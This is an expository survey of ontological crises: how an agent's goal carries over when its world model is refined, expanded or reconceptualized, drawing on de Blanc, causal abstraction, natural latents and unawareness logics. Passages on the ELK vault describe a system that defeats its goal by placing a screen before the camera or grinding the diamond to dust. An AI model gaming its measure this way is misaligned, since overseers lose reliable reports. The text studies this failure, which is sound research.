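Selfish preferences become ambiguous in a different case, when a person is copied. Suppose Ann wants coffee tomorrow and values it at 10. Overnight, a machine replaces her with two exact copies, and only one of them gets coffee. The outcome is worth 10 if one satisfied Ann is enough, 5 if the copies count equally, and 0 if both must have coffee. But as long as each person has one successor, "I get coffee" keeps its old meaning. The two-copy states don't correspond to any old state, so this is an expansion.

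Dai observes that people mostly keep their everyday ontology and use physics for particular problems, so they never have to define pain in terms of particles. He doubts this habit will last in a future with many copies of a person or with minds that merge.

### Outcomes and strategies that a goal never ranked

Many worries about AI systems concern outcomes that nobody thought of when setting the goal. Suppose the vault's designers assign utility 1 to "the diamond is intact in the vault" and 0 to "somebody has stolen it". The system then finds a plan that grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust on the pedestal. Neither description fits this outcome, so becoming aware of it is an expansion, and it has no utility until somebody assigns one.

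Discovering an unforeseen strategy can be a refinement rather than an expansion. Under Karni and Vierø's construction of states, a new act with familiar consequences only splits the existing states. Putting the screen in front of the camera is such an act, because it leads to theft, a consequence the designers have already ranked.

Suppose instead that they had ranked videos, assigning 1 to any video that shows the diamond. The state "the video shows the diamond" then splits into a version with a real diamond and one with a screen, and both inherit the 1. If locking the doors gives a 0.9 chance of a good video and using the screen gives 0.99, the system chooses the screen. An expansion leaves a gap in the utilities that somebody may notice, but here the default for refinements assigns the wrong utility to the screen version without any warning.

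### Do old concepts have a boundary in new cases?

A dispute that followed the ELK report concerns how far an automatic method could extend a human concept. The method receives a predictor and correct human answers to a yes-or-no question on a set of easy cases. It has to produce a reporter that meets two conditions:

- **Safety:** the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
- **Generalization:** it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

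Sceptics argue that such a method would be too powerful. Since every new "yes" is correct, one can add it to the easy set and run the method again. If 50 hard cases have the true answer "yes", at most 50 rounds will find them all, as long as a suitable predictor is available each time. The method would then extend concepts like "diamond" to situations that nobody had in mind when they used the word. To do that properly, the sceptics say, it would need information about what people value, but the training data contained only plain factual answers.

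They illustrate this with surgery that turns a dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and starves, so it is unclear whether the operation left it healthy. Mirroring a diamond in the same way wouldn't bother anyone. A method that distinguished the cases where mirroring matters from those where it doesn't would have learned something about our purposes that was not in its data.

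Critics reply that the argument assumes its conclusion. It moves from cases where the question has an objective answer to cases where the question's meaning is in doubt. Old concepts don't need to apply clearly to every case. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" for a diamond that a machine has taken apart and rebuilt, and a planner that requires a clear "yes" could choose a plan that keeps the diamond whole.

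On the map test, the critics are defending a partial map, defined only on new states that settle the old question. That is enough to defeat the claim of impossibility, which the sceptics admit they have not formally proved. But the mirror-image dog is still a problem, because the reporter has to recognize that the case is ambiguous. "Its organs work" and "it can live on ordinary food" coincided in every easy case, as "Bob" and "a tenant" did in the shower example. A cautious reporter would answer "yes" only if both were true, so it would need to know that being able to live on ordinary food matters.

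### The verdicts and what they depend on

Several of these classifications depend on how the example is described. The diamond maximizer undergoes a refinement if its states list nuclei and bonds, but a reconceptualization if they are quantum states in which bonds come in degrees. The screen splits an old state whether the goal ranks diamonds or videos, but the inherited utility is right in only one of these cases. If the vault's designers had included "anything else" in their goal, the dust would refine that state, as new possibilities refine any catch-all. To classify the predictor, pain and the mirror-image dog, one would first have to settle what the new states determine.

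| Before | After | Kind | What carries over | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon atoms are basic | Nuclei with six protons | Refinement | The count of carbon atoms | Whether isotopes matter |
| Atoms have a bond or don't | Bonds come in degrees | Reconceptualization (approximate reduction) | The count for ordinary diamonds | Where a bond ends |
| One token per atom | One record per crystal | None, only a renaming | Everything, given the map | Nothing, once designers can read the format |
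| Human's variable for the diamond's location | Predictor's variable for each point in space | Refinement, between two parties | "The diamond is in the vault" | Which map training will find |
| Human's familiar variables | Predictor without them | Open | Predictions of the video | Whether any map exists |
| Miasma | Viruses | Reconceptualization (elimination) | Explanations of shared illness | Answers where miasma's roles come apart |
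| Belief in God | Disbelief | Change of belief | The old propositions and utilities | What to pursue if the goal becomes idle |
| Coins as basic objects | Particles | Refinement, nearly | The location of ordinary coins | Borderline coins |
| One successor per person | Copies are possible | Expansion | Goals in worlds without copies | How to count copies |
| Diamond intact or stolen | It may also be dust | Expansion | The ranking of the old outcomes | The value of dust |
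| Temperature in a classical gas | Temperature in a quantum gas | Reconceptualization, but not for this goal | The goal at room temperature | Which definition applies in the cold |

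## Building an approximate translation between two models

When no exact translation exists between two models, an agent may still be able to keep most of its goal by using an approximate one. De Blanc proposes a way to compute such a translation from the models' behaviour alone. Later work on causal abstraction and natural latents gives conditions under which a translation is exact or certain to exist.

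### Two finite models and two maps

De Blanc works with models that have finitely many hidden states. The current state determines the probabilities of the agent's sensor readings, and the current state and the agent's action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A model with n states therefore consists of an n × n transition matrix T(a) for each action a, and an output matrix A with one row for each sensor reading. Each column of these matrices corresponds to one state and sums to 1.

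Let the old model O₀ have n₀ states and the new model O₁ have n₁. The translation map φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, so it is a matrix with n₀ rows and n₁ columns. De Blanc also builds a map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ even though it may not be a true inverse. He wants φ to depend on how the models behave, not on what their states are called. If the models are nearly the same apart from those names, φ should be close to a renaming.

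A good pair of maps lets either model stand in for the other:

- **Transitions:** Suppose someone translates a new state into the old model, takes action a there and translates the result back. This should give roughly what the new model predicts, so φ⁻¹T₀(a)φ should be close to T₁(a). Likewise, φT₁(a)φ⁻¹ should be close to T₀(a).
- **Sensor readings:** A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

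De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

which is 0 when the two agree and grows as q gives less probability to what actually happens. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The maps φ and φ⁻¹ should minimize the total

Σ D(T₁(a) ‖ φ⁻¹T₀(a)φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀(a) ‖ φT₁(a)φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

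where the sums run over actions. The output terms here follow de Blanc's prose. His printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ where this one has A₀φ, and φA₁φ⁻¹ where this one has A₁φ⁻¹. Those products don't work, because A₀ has one row per sensor reading while φ⁻¹ has one column per old state, and the two numbers generally differ.

The translated goal, U∘φ, gives each new state the average utility of the old states it might correspond to, weighted by φ. De Blanc suggests that programmers could translate a goal into a family of ontologies before they turn the agent on, so that it always has a complete utility function.

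### A corridor with a fifth cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

No merging of the five new cells into the old ones respects the moves, so this is not a refinement in which one old cell is split into two. Suppose f sends each new cell to an old cell, and moving then translating always gives the same result as translating then moving.

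1. A step left from new cell 1 leads back to cell 1. So f must send it to an old cell with the same property, and only old cell 1 has it.
2. Stepping right from there, f must send new cells 2, 3 and 4 to old cells 2, 3 and 4. It must also send new cell 5 to old cell 4, because a step right from old cell 4 leads nowhere.
3. A step left from new cell 5 leads to new cell 4, which f sends to old cell 4. But a step left from old cell 4 leads to old cell 3, so f has failed.

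Allowing f to give probabilities doesn't help, because the only distribution that a step left leaves unchanged is still the one that puts all the probability on old cell 1. So the five-cell corridor does not refine the dynamics of the four-cell one, and the best available map is approximate.

De Blanc searched for φ by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The best of ten runs gave this map:

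| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new middle cell splits almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. The reverse map sends the old end cells to the new end cells, and sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715 and to the middle cell with probability 0.270. The probabilities for old cell 3 are nearly a mirror image of those for old cell 2.

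φ splits the middle cell because of how the divergence penalizes errors. Every move in the corridor is deterministic, so each column adds to the divergence the negative logarithm of the probability that the translation gives to the actual result. Suppose φ sent the middle cell entirely to old cell 2. A step left from there leads to old cell 1, which translates back to new cell 1. The actual result, new cell 2, would have probability 0, and the penalty would be infinite. Such a map could avoid this only by making the reverse translation of old cell 1 less certain.

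### Two goals in the longer corridor

De Blanc gives the agent the goal of standing at the right end of the corridor, represented by the utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) in the old model. These translate to (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) in the new model, so the agent should stand at the new right end. He considers, as a stretch, that it might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected, but the method gives that position a utility of 0. The translation preserves the goal because the right end has its own sensor reading in both models.

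Suppose the goal had been to stand in the second cell, with utilities (0, 1, 0, 0). The same φ turns these into (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The agent still likes cell 2 best, but it values the middle cell about half as much. It would prefer a guaranteed place in the middle cell, worth 0.503, to a 50/50 gamble between cell 2 and the right end, worth 0.5.

In the old corridor, the second cell was one step from the left wall and two steps from the right wall. These descriptions now refer to cell 2 and cell 3 respectively. Programmers who wanted the agent near something on the left would choose (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and programmers counting from the right would choose (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The translated goal matches neither, and it isn't an even compromise, which would give both cells 0.5. The transition and output matrices contain no information about which wall mattered.

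### Objections to the method

De Blanc notes that his method assumes the agent's sensors and motors stay the same and both models use equally long time steps. He adds that it doesn't yet cover continuous models and that the search becomes intractable for large models. Even in the corridor, his program found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, although better ones exist. An agent that stopped at one of these could adopt a worse translation of its goal without noticing.

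In a LessWrong discussion of Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one commenter agrees that the problem is important but considers the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. The second-cell goal supports this worry, since a better search algorithm would find a better φ but wouldn't reveal what the programmers had meant.

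Another commenter asks why de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric (D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) generally differ). De Blanc doesn't defend the choice. One point in the divergence's favour is that it heavily penalizes a translation for ruling out something that happens. But a different measure could produce a different φ, and therefore different utilities, so the choice needs an argument.

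One can also accept φ and still object to U∘φ. Suppose an agent on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, values each position at its number. It then learns that each position consists of ten smaller ones, so there are 100, numbered 0 to 99. U∘φ gives each small position the utility of the large one containing it, so the agent gains nothing by moving from 70 to 79 but gains a full unit by moving from 79 to 80. It probably wanted utility to rise steadily, as it does under the function (y − 4.5)/10, where y is the new position. This function has the same average as U∘φ over each block of ten.

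A probabilistic φ can blur the steps, as it does for the middle cell of the corridor. But many utility functions have the same averages, so the agent needs a further preference, such as one for smooth or simple functions, to choose among them. The right preference depends on the goal. Smoothing suits an agent that wants to get as far along the line as possible, but not one that has to be exactly at the end.

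An agent that has just changed its theory also usually has more to go on than two sets of matrices. Special relativity came with rules for adding velocities and for turning accelerations into new velocities, and these rules reduce to the old ones at low speeds. Someone who has such information should use it to build φ and keep de Blanc's criterion as a check. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the subject of part of the next section, aims to avoid a separate translation for each new ontology.)

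### Causal abstraction

Research on causal abstraction studies when a coarse model gives exactly the right predictions about a system that a finer model also describes. After an awareness change, the old model is often the coarse one. The models are structural equation models, in which an equation determines each variable's value from other variables and background factors. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

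Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define an *exact transformation* with two maps. One, τ, turns values of the fine variables into values of the coarse ones, as φ does, but without probabilities. The other, ω, turns fine interventions into coarse ones. The maps must meet three conditions:

- Every intervention in the coarse model corresponds to at least one in the fine model.
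- If one fine intervention extends another, the corresponding coarse intervention extends the other's counterpart or equals it.
- For every allowed fine intervention i, performing i and then applying τ gives the same probabilities as performing ω(i) in the coarse model.

Their main theorem shows that people can then reason about a sequence of interventions using only the coarse model. If someone makes one intervention and later adds another, both models give the same result at each stage. Without the condition about extensions, adding the second intervention in the coarse model might require undoing the first.

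They also prove that averages can form an exact coarse model when every cause has the same total effect. Imagine three taps that fill two tanks, with each tap splitting its water between the tanks in some fixed way. If no water is lost, the average amount per tank is always 3/2 of the average per tap. Taps that deliver 2, 4 and 6 litres average 4, and the tanks then average 6. In general the factor is an/m, for n causes, m effects and a total effect of a for each cause. (Rubenstein and colleagues print a/m, which Beckers and Halpern correct.)

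Now suppose the third tap leaks half its water. Setting the taps to 2, 4 and 6 litres leaves an average of 4.5 litres in the tanks, while setting them to 6, 4 and 2 leaves 5.5. Both settings average 4 litres per tap, so "set the average to 4" no longer has a definite effect, and the translation fails.

Rubenstein and colleagues use cholesterol as a real example of this failure. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave conflicting results. Rubenstein and colleagues report a consensus that one component, LDL, raises the risk and another, HDL, lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise total cholesterol by the same amount but have opposite effects on the risk.

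Under the map test, splitting total cholesterol into LDL and HDL is a refinement combined with a change of belief, because "the total is 200" translates exactly to the set of all LDL and HDL pairs that add up to 200. A goal about the total still translates exactly too, but someone who chose that goal to prevent heart disease should now give it up.

### Ruling out accidental matches

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that exact transformations can hold between unrelated models. This happens with any two models if the only allowed intervention in each is to do nothing and each is certain to end up in one particular state. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, using a map τ that sends everything to the other model's certain state.

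They therefore require a match for every probability distribution over the fine model's background factors. According to their theorem, this holds exactly when some map τᵤ sends fine background conditions u to coarse ones such that

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τᵤ(u), ω(i)),

where M_L(u, i) is the result of intervention i in the fine model under conditions u, and M_H is the same for the coarse model. The two models then agree case by case as well as on average.

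This still allows some odd pairs of models. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model, and the two are independent in another. If the first model allows only interventions on X₁, and the second allows only setting both variables to the same value, each model counts as a transformation of the other, although only the first has a causal link between the variables. Beckers and Halpern rule this out by letting τ determine which interventions correspond, and by requiring τ to reach every state of the coarser model.

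Their strictest notion, *constructive abstraction*, sorts the fine variables into separate groups, each of which determines one coarse variable, though some fine variables may be left over. Every coarse intervention must also have a counterpart in the fine model. In an example from Lorenz and Tull's *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), 99 people vote on a petition after a campaign that can run two advertisements. The coarse model divides the voters into three groups of 33, records only how many in each group vote yes, and gives the result as accepted or not. The petition is accepted if it gets more than 49 yes votes.

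Suppose someone fixes the first group's votes so that 20 are yes, and the other groups then cast 18 and 12 yes votes. The fine model counts 50 yes votes and accepts the petition. The coarse model adds the three group totals and also accepts it, whichever 20 people in the first group voted yes. If one member of that group had a veto, the result would depend on whether that person was among the 20, and the coarse model would no longer be an abstraction of the fine one.

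Beckers and Halpern also describe an easily missed failure. A fine model contains an object's mass, speed and height, and the coarse model contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass rules out no combination of energies, because speed and height could still be anything. Changing the mass therefore counts as doing nothing in the coarse model if τ determines the interventions. But doubling the mass of a 1 kg object moving at 1 metre per second, 1 metre up, raises its kinetic energy from 0.5 to 1 joule and its potential energy from 9.81 to 19.62 joules, so the abstraction works only if nobody intervenes on mass alone.

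Lorenz and Tull bring these definitions together under one equation. If Q_H is a question one can put to the coarse model, such as the effect of an intervention, and Q_L is the corresponding question for the fine model, then

Q_H ∘ τ = τ ∘ Q_L.

Translating the inputs and then querying the coarse model gives the same result as querying the fine model and then translating its output. This generalizes the action test used on the corridor, where Q was a step left or right.

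A weaker version covers cases where a researcher can't test arbitrary values. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the fine model on one input, records some internal values and inserts them into a run on another input. This suits neural networks, whose workings are fully known but hard to interpret. Any agreement found this way covers only values the network actually produces.

Lorenz and Tull extend the equation to quantum circuits, with a classical causal model as the coarse description. They call this a first step and intend it for explaining quantum AI systems. The equation has to hold only for chosen questions, which is useful in an ontological crisis because those can be the questions a particular goal depends on.

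Most real translations are only approximate. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) shows that when τ groups the variables separately and the two models meet a consistency condition, one can split an approximate abstraction into two steps. The first replaces the fine model with a similar one, and the second is an exact abstraction from that model to the coarse one. One can then locate the error in particular fine-level equations. The size of the measured error depends on how one measures distance between coarse outcomes, and the choice of measure also matters for de Blanc.

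### Natural latents

Causal abstraction requires both models, but an agent might also want to know in advance which of its concepts will carry over to a model that nobody has yet thought of. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result of this kind for latent variables, which are not directly observed but which a model uses to explain observations.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. X₁ and X₂ must be independent once the value of either latent is known, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call *mediation*. Alice's latent is *natural* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own.

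Their main theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ_A. Λ_B accounts for everything they share, so it must also determine Λ_A. For the other direction, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since either one accounts for the connection between them. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if each observable determines it.

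For example, two sealed envelopes might each contain a card. The cards always have the same colour, but their numbers are unrelated. Colour is a natural latent because either card reveals it and the numbers are independent given the colour. If Bob explains the matching colours by which factory printed the cards, his variable, the factory, must determine the colour.

Now suppose the cards have no numbers, red and black are equally likely, and the two cards' colours match only 90% of the time. Alice could explain the connection by the first card's colour and Bob by the second's. Their predictions are identical, but knowing Bob's variable still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. No natural latent exists here, and the remaining uncertainty shows that the translation between their variables fails.

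The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only nearly met. Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and finds the median of each batch, which is roughly whether heads or tails came up more often. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about one batch's median that remains after seeing the other batch. It averages only 0.058 bits, mostly because of coins that are close to fair. By the theorem for two observables, the uncertainty about the median given the bias is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

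Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's main examples. Any sizeable part of a gas at equilibrium is enough to estimate its temperature, and distant parts are nearly independent once that temperature is known. This fits with how well, in a warm room, the temperature goal survived the change to quantum mechanics.

The guarantee requires both models to agree about X₁ and X₂, and after an awareness change they often don't. The corridor takes three steps to cross in the old model and four in the new one, so the theorem doesn't apply to the corridor. It can still apply to the part of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of observables, and a goal may depend on something that isn't a natural latent. In the vault used to explain eliciting latent knowledge, for example, a screen in front of the camera breaks redundancy, because the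 video no longer determines where the diamond is. Even when a translation must exist, the theorem doesn't identify which of Bob's variables to translate.

### Checking a proposed translation

Anyone with a candidate map can run three checks on it. The last column of the table applies them to de Blanc's published maps.

| Check | What to compare | How failure shows | The corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
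| Round trip | An old state with the result of translating it into the new model and back | It returns as a different old state | The ends return exactly, the inner cells with probability about 0.85 |
| Prediction | Sensor readings in a new state with those in its translation | The readings differ | Nearly exact for all five cells |
| Agreement under actions | Acting in the new model with translating, acting in the old one and translating back | The results differ | A step right from cell 2 should lead to cell 3, which gets a probability of only 0.283 |

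The direction of the round trip matters. Even a perfect refinement loses detail on the way from new to old, so only the trip from old to new and back has to preserve everything. De Blanc describes both trips as nearly recovering the original information. That is generous for the new middle cell, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. (His printed matrix also gives old cell 3 a 0.137 chance of returning as old cell 1, but multiplying his maps gives 0.001.)

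The prediction check can't detect mistakes among cells 2, 3 and 4 of the corridor, because all three produce the same sensor reading. We have to check the moves to see that the translation tends to skip cell 3. After a step right from cell 2, it gives cell 4 a probability of 0.715.

An agent can tolerate some of these errors because it plans with the new model and uses φ only to assign utilities, so it makes sense to run the round trip on the goal as well. The right-end goal returns unchanged as (0, 0, 0, 1), but the second-cell goal returns as roughly (0, 0.85, 0.14, 0), which shows the programmers that the translation has blurred a distinction they cared about.

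A wrong map can still pass every check. Suppose a coin lies under a cup that the agent can never lift, and both models have the states "heads" and "tails". The two states produce the same sensor readings, and no action changes either of them. A map that swaps heads and tails then has a perfect round trip and scores as well as the correct map, but it turns the goal "the coin shows heads" into its opposite. De Blanc's method can't avoid this because it ignores the names of the states by design.

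## Formal theories that change the language or the event algebra

De Blanc's method translates between one particular pair of models. More general theories describe how an agent's vocabulary can grow, or how an agent can reason about events that break the ordinary rules for "and" and "or". Three changes from earlier sections show how far each theory reaches:

- *Isotopes.* An agent whose model contained only "carbon" learns that a carbon atom can be carbon-12 or carbon-13. Its goal gives a utility of 1 to each carbon atom.
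- *Simultaneity.* An agent with a Newtonian model gives special relativity full credence. Its goal depends on whether a child in a distant galaxy had been born when a sprinter on Earth passed a bystander.
- *Spin.* An agent thought that every electron has both a vertical spin (up or down) and a horizontal one (right or left). It then adopts quantum mechanics. Its goal gives a utility of 1 to an electron that is up and right.

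### State spaces with different vocabularies

In 1998, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed that standard state-space models cannot adequately represent unawareness. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2003), in *Interactive Unawareness and Speculative Trade*, responded by using many state spaces, each with its own vocabulary, and ordering them by expressive power. A projection maps a richer space onto the whole of a poorer one, taking each state to the one that remains when the extra vocabulary is dropped.

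Suppose there are three basic facts, p, q and r. Each subset of these facts has its own state space, which makes eight spaces with 27 states in total. The event "r is true" contains nine of these states, and "r is false" contains another nine. The remaining nine belong to spaces that don't include r. An agent is unaware of r if all the states the agent considers possible are among these last nine.

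The structure is suited to modelling people whose vocabularies differ. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, a firm is worth 100, but a lawsuit would reduce its value by 10 and an innovation would raise it by 10. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit, and the buyer only of the innovation. The owner therefore expects the firm to be worth 90 or 100 and wants to sell at 100, while the buyer expects it to be worth 100 or 110 and wants to buy at that price. A modeller can describe both people using a richer space that covers both the lawsuit and the innovation.

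Heifetz and colleagues require such a space for any two vocabularies, so in effect they assume from the start that any two models have a common refinement.

Isotopes satisfy this assumption. The projection drops the number of neutrons, so "this atom is carbon" keeps its truth conditions and the old utility function can be carried over using the projection. But the structure contains no probabilities and no rule for moving from one vocabulary to another. It supplies only a map that a rule for credences or goals could use.

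For simultaneity, the projection would have to assign a single Newtonian answer to each relativistic state. Each reference frame gives a candidate projection, but the structure allows only one between any two spaces. A modeller could restore the projection by adding a preferred frame to each state, much as Hendrik Lorentz kept an undetectable aether. But the agent would then no longer hold the theory it had adopted.

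Pairing every quantum spin state with each of the four classical states would provide the projections. But the classical state in each pair would describe nothing the agent still believes in, as with the pairs for the globe and the flat Earth.

The assumption is hard to remove because of how the states are defined. According to *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness*, the structure arises naturally when each state is a maximally consistent set of formulas, meaning a complete and contradiction-free description in some language. A richer language then has the same logic and includes every sentence of the poorer one, so an agent who moves to it gains words without having to give any up.

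### Beliefs that a new word can unsettle

AGM, the standard theory of belief revision, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes how someone should revise their beliefs in light of new information without giving up more than necessary, and it assumes a fixed vocabulary. *Awareness and AGM Belief Revision* (Schipper, 2026) extends the theory to the state spaces of Heifetz and colleagues.

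Schipper uses tautologies to separate awareness from information. "You have cuppacupitis or you don't" rules out no possibility, but anyone who hears it becomes aware of cuppacupitis, a disease he made up. A contradiction about cuppacupitis also makes the listener aware of it.

Schipper has different rules for knowledge, which must be true, and belief, which can be false. When someone's awareness grows, she still knows what she knew before. She keeps exactly the states she considered possible and describes them in more detail. Schipper calls this a qualitative counterpart of Reverse Bayesianism.

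His example for belief is a patient who is aware of chest pain and artery disease, and is convinced that the pain always comes from artery disease. She has four states, and when she is in pain she considers only one possible. Hearing of cuppacupitis doubles the states to eight. Under the rule for knowledge, she would consider two possible, artery disease with and without cuppacupitis. Under the rule for belief, she considers four possible, including two in which she has no artery disease.

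The rule for belief restores an old state if the patient would have had the same beliefs in it. If she had had chest pain but healthy arteries, she would also have been convinced that she had artery disease, so her conviction could have been false without her noticing.

This is sensible when the new idea is another possible cause of the pain. But the rule takes no account of what the new idea is. If she heard of a new kind of tea, she would have to doubt her diagnosis to the same extent. A condition of relevance, like the one Steele and Stefánsson place on Reverse Bayesianism, would prevent this. (As printed, the rule also covers tautologies that she could already express, which would contradict the belief she started with. It only makes sense for events that raise her awareness.)

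In the isotope example, a chemist who knows that a sample is carbon still knows it after hearing of carbon-13, though one who only believes it may start to doubt it. The simultaneity and spin examples don't fit this theory either, because every old event remains expressible. Schipper thinks one could add probabilities, and that the rule for knowledge would then yield Reverse Bayesianism. He doesn't discuss goals.

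### Placeholders for missing concepts

People often suspect that they lack a concept without being able to say which. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) represent this suspicion with *shadow propositions*, placeholders that are true or false in a state although the agent doesn't understand what they mean. Unlike a catch-all, which adds a state to the agent's list, a shadow proposition adds an unexplained detail to a state.

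When the agent becomes aware of a new proposition, she revises her model in three steps:

1. She drops every state with too few placeholders for the new proposition, because such a state implied that she wasn't missing anything of the kind.
2. She scales up the credences of the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. In each remaining state she replaces a placeholder with the new proposition, which takes over its truth value. If several placeholders could be replaced, the state splits and its credence is divided.

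Suppose a chemist is wondering whether lead from different mines always has the same atomic weight. With invented credences, her model is:

| State | Before | After she hears of isotopes |
|---|---|---|
| No concept is missing, and the weights agree | 0.6 | dropped |
| A concept is missing, and the weights agree | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| A concept is missing, and the weights differ | 0.3 | 0.75 |

Her credence that the weights agree falls from 0.7 to 0.25 before anyone has weighed anything. This violates Reverse Bayesianism, but reasonably, since she already thought that a missing concept would make different weights likely. Halpern and Piermont give a similar example in which someone watches another person act strangely. When he discovers that he had overlooked something, he thinks it more likely that the other person has a good reason for doing so.

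In step 3, if a state contains one true placeholder and one false one, the agent must decide how likely the new proposition is to be each of them. Her old model doesn't provide these probabilities, which determine her credence in the new proposition.

It can also affect what she is willing to pay. In another example from Halpern and Piermont, a restaurant has quality 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a meal is worth the restaurant's quality. A customer who has never heard of restaurant ratings values a meal at 1.75. A restaurant of quality 2 now shows her its rating. If she matches the rating with a placeholder that is true only at quality 2, the meal is worth 2 to her. If she matches it with a placeholder that is true at both 1 and 2, the meal is worth only 4/3 to her, so the restaurant would have done better to hide its rating.

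This theory fits the isotope case well and carries over credences. The customer assigns utilities to qualities she understood all along, so the theory has no rule for a goal whose terms change.

The simultaneity and spin examples don't fit this framework. Different states can have different languages, but every state the agent considers possible must include all the propositions she is aware of. Replacing a placeholder also doesn't change familiar propositions or their truth values. A relativistic state would therefore have to make "the child had been born when the sprinter passed" true or false without specifying a reference frame, and a quantum state would have to give both spins definite values.

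A theory of reconceptualization might reverse the replacement, turning a familiar proposition back into a placeholder. The Newtonian agent is in roughly this position, since it finds that it did not fully understand "at the same time".

### States that leave questions open

Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, uses states that do not have to settle every question, which he calls possibilities. Such a state could perhaps leave simultaneity and horizontal spin open. Some possibilities are more specific than others, and an agent's awareness determines which distinctions she can draw among them. She is aware of an event E if, starting from any possibility she is aware of, she can apply the distinction between E and not-E.

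Holliday's approach improves on that of Heifetz and colleagues in two ways. First, it doesn't define awareness in terms of knowledge. Heifetz and colleagues count an agent as unaware of something when she doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. By that definition, an investor who wrongly believes he knows that a firm is profitable is unaware of its profitability, even if he thinks about it constantly. Second, Holliday's events form a Boolean algebra, unlike theirs.

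The model cannot represent spin because its events form a Boolean algebra. If a possibility settles neither E nor not-E, the model must contain a more specific possibility in which E is true and another in which E is false, so more detail could always settle an open question. "Up" leaves the horizontal spin open, so the model would need a possibility that is both up and right, which quantum mechanics does not allow.

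For simultaneity, one could fill the gap by naming a frame, but the agent would then have to treat the right frame as an unknown fact. With a credence of 0.5 in the sprinter's frame and 0.5 in the bystander's, it would give a utility of 0.5 to a child who had been born in only one of them. That may be a tolerable compromise, but relativity implies that there is no fact about which frame is right. Isotopes don't raise this problem, because they add detail. Holliday's model is static, so it has no rule for carrying over credences or goals.

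### New sentences and new dimensions

In *Bayesianism and Language Change*, Jon Williamson (2003) argues that changes of language pose a serious challenge to Bayesians. He outlines a method for revising credences when a language built from finitely many basic propositions changes.

An agent can accommodate isotopes by adding a basic sentence, such as "this atom has seven neutrons". For simultaneity, it could drop the old sentence and add one for each frame it cares about. But the list of sentences doesn't show how "born when the sprinter passed, in the sprinter's frame" relates to the sentence it replaced, so the agent must get that information elsewhere. The method can't accommodate spin because its language obeys the distributive law. The method covers the agent's credences but not its goals.

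Peter Gärdenfors, the G in AGM, and Frank Zenker have a framework in which concepts themselves can change shape. In *Theory change as dimensional change* (2013), they describe a scientific theory by its dimensions, such as mass, position and time. They distinguish five types of change:

1. adding or deleting special laws
2. changing a scale or metric
3. changing the importance of dimensions
4. changing which dimensions are separable
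5. adding or deleting dimensions

They conclude that theories usually change more gradually than talk of scientific revolutions suggests, and that only replacing dimensions comes close to a revolution. Their case study covers the change from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity.

Discovering isotopes adds a dimension, the number of neutrons. This is the last type of change on the list, but the map test classifies it as a refinement, the kind that makes it easiest to adapt a goal. The size of a change in a theory is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to adapt its users' goals.

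Simultaneity involves a change in separability. In Newtonian mechanics, one can give the time of an event without mentioning its place. In special relativity, an observer moving at speed v along a line assigns an event the time

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

where t and x are its time and place according to an observer at rest. The new time depends on the old place, so the two dimensions no longer separate. This identifies what went wrong with "at the same time" better than any of the theories about vocabulary do. It still gives the agent no frame to use and no credence or utility for the new propositions.

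The case study doesn't extend to quantum mechanics. Classical spin has a value on each of two dimensions, but an electron in quantum mechanics has no such pair of values. Calling this a replacement of dimensions would not supply a translation.

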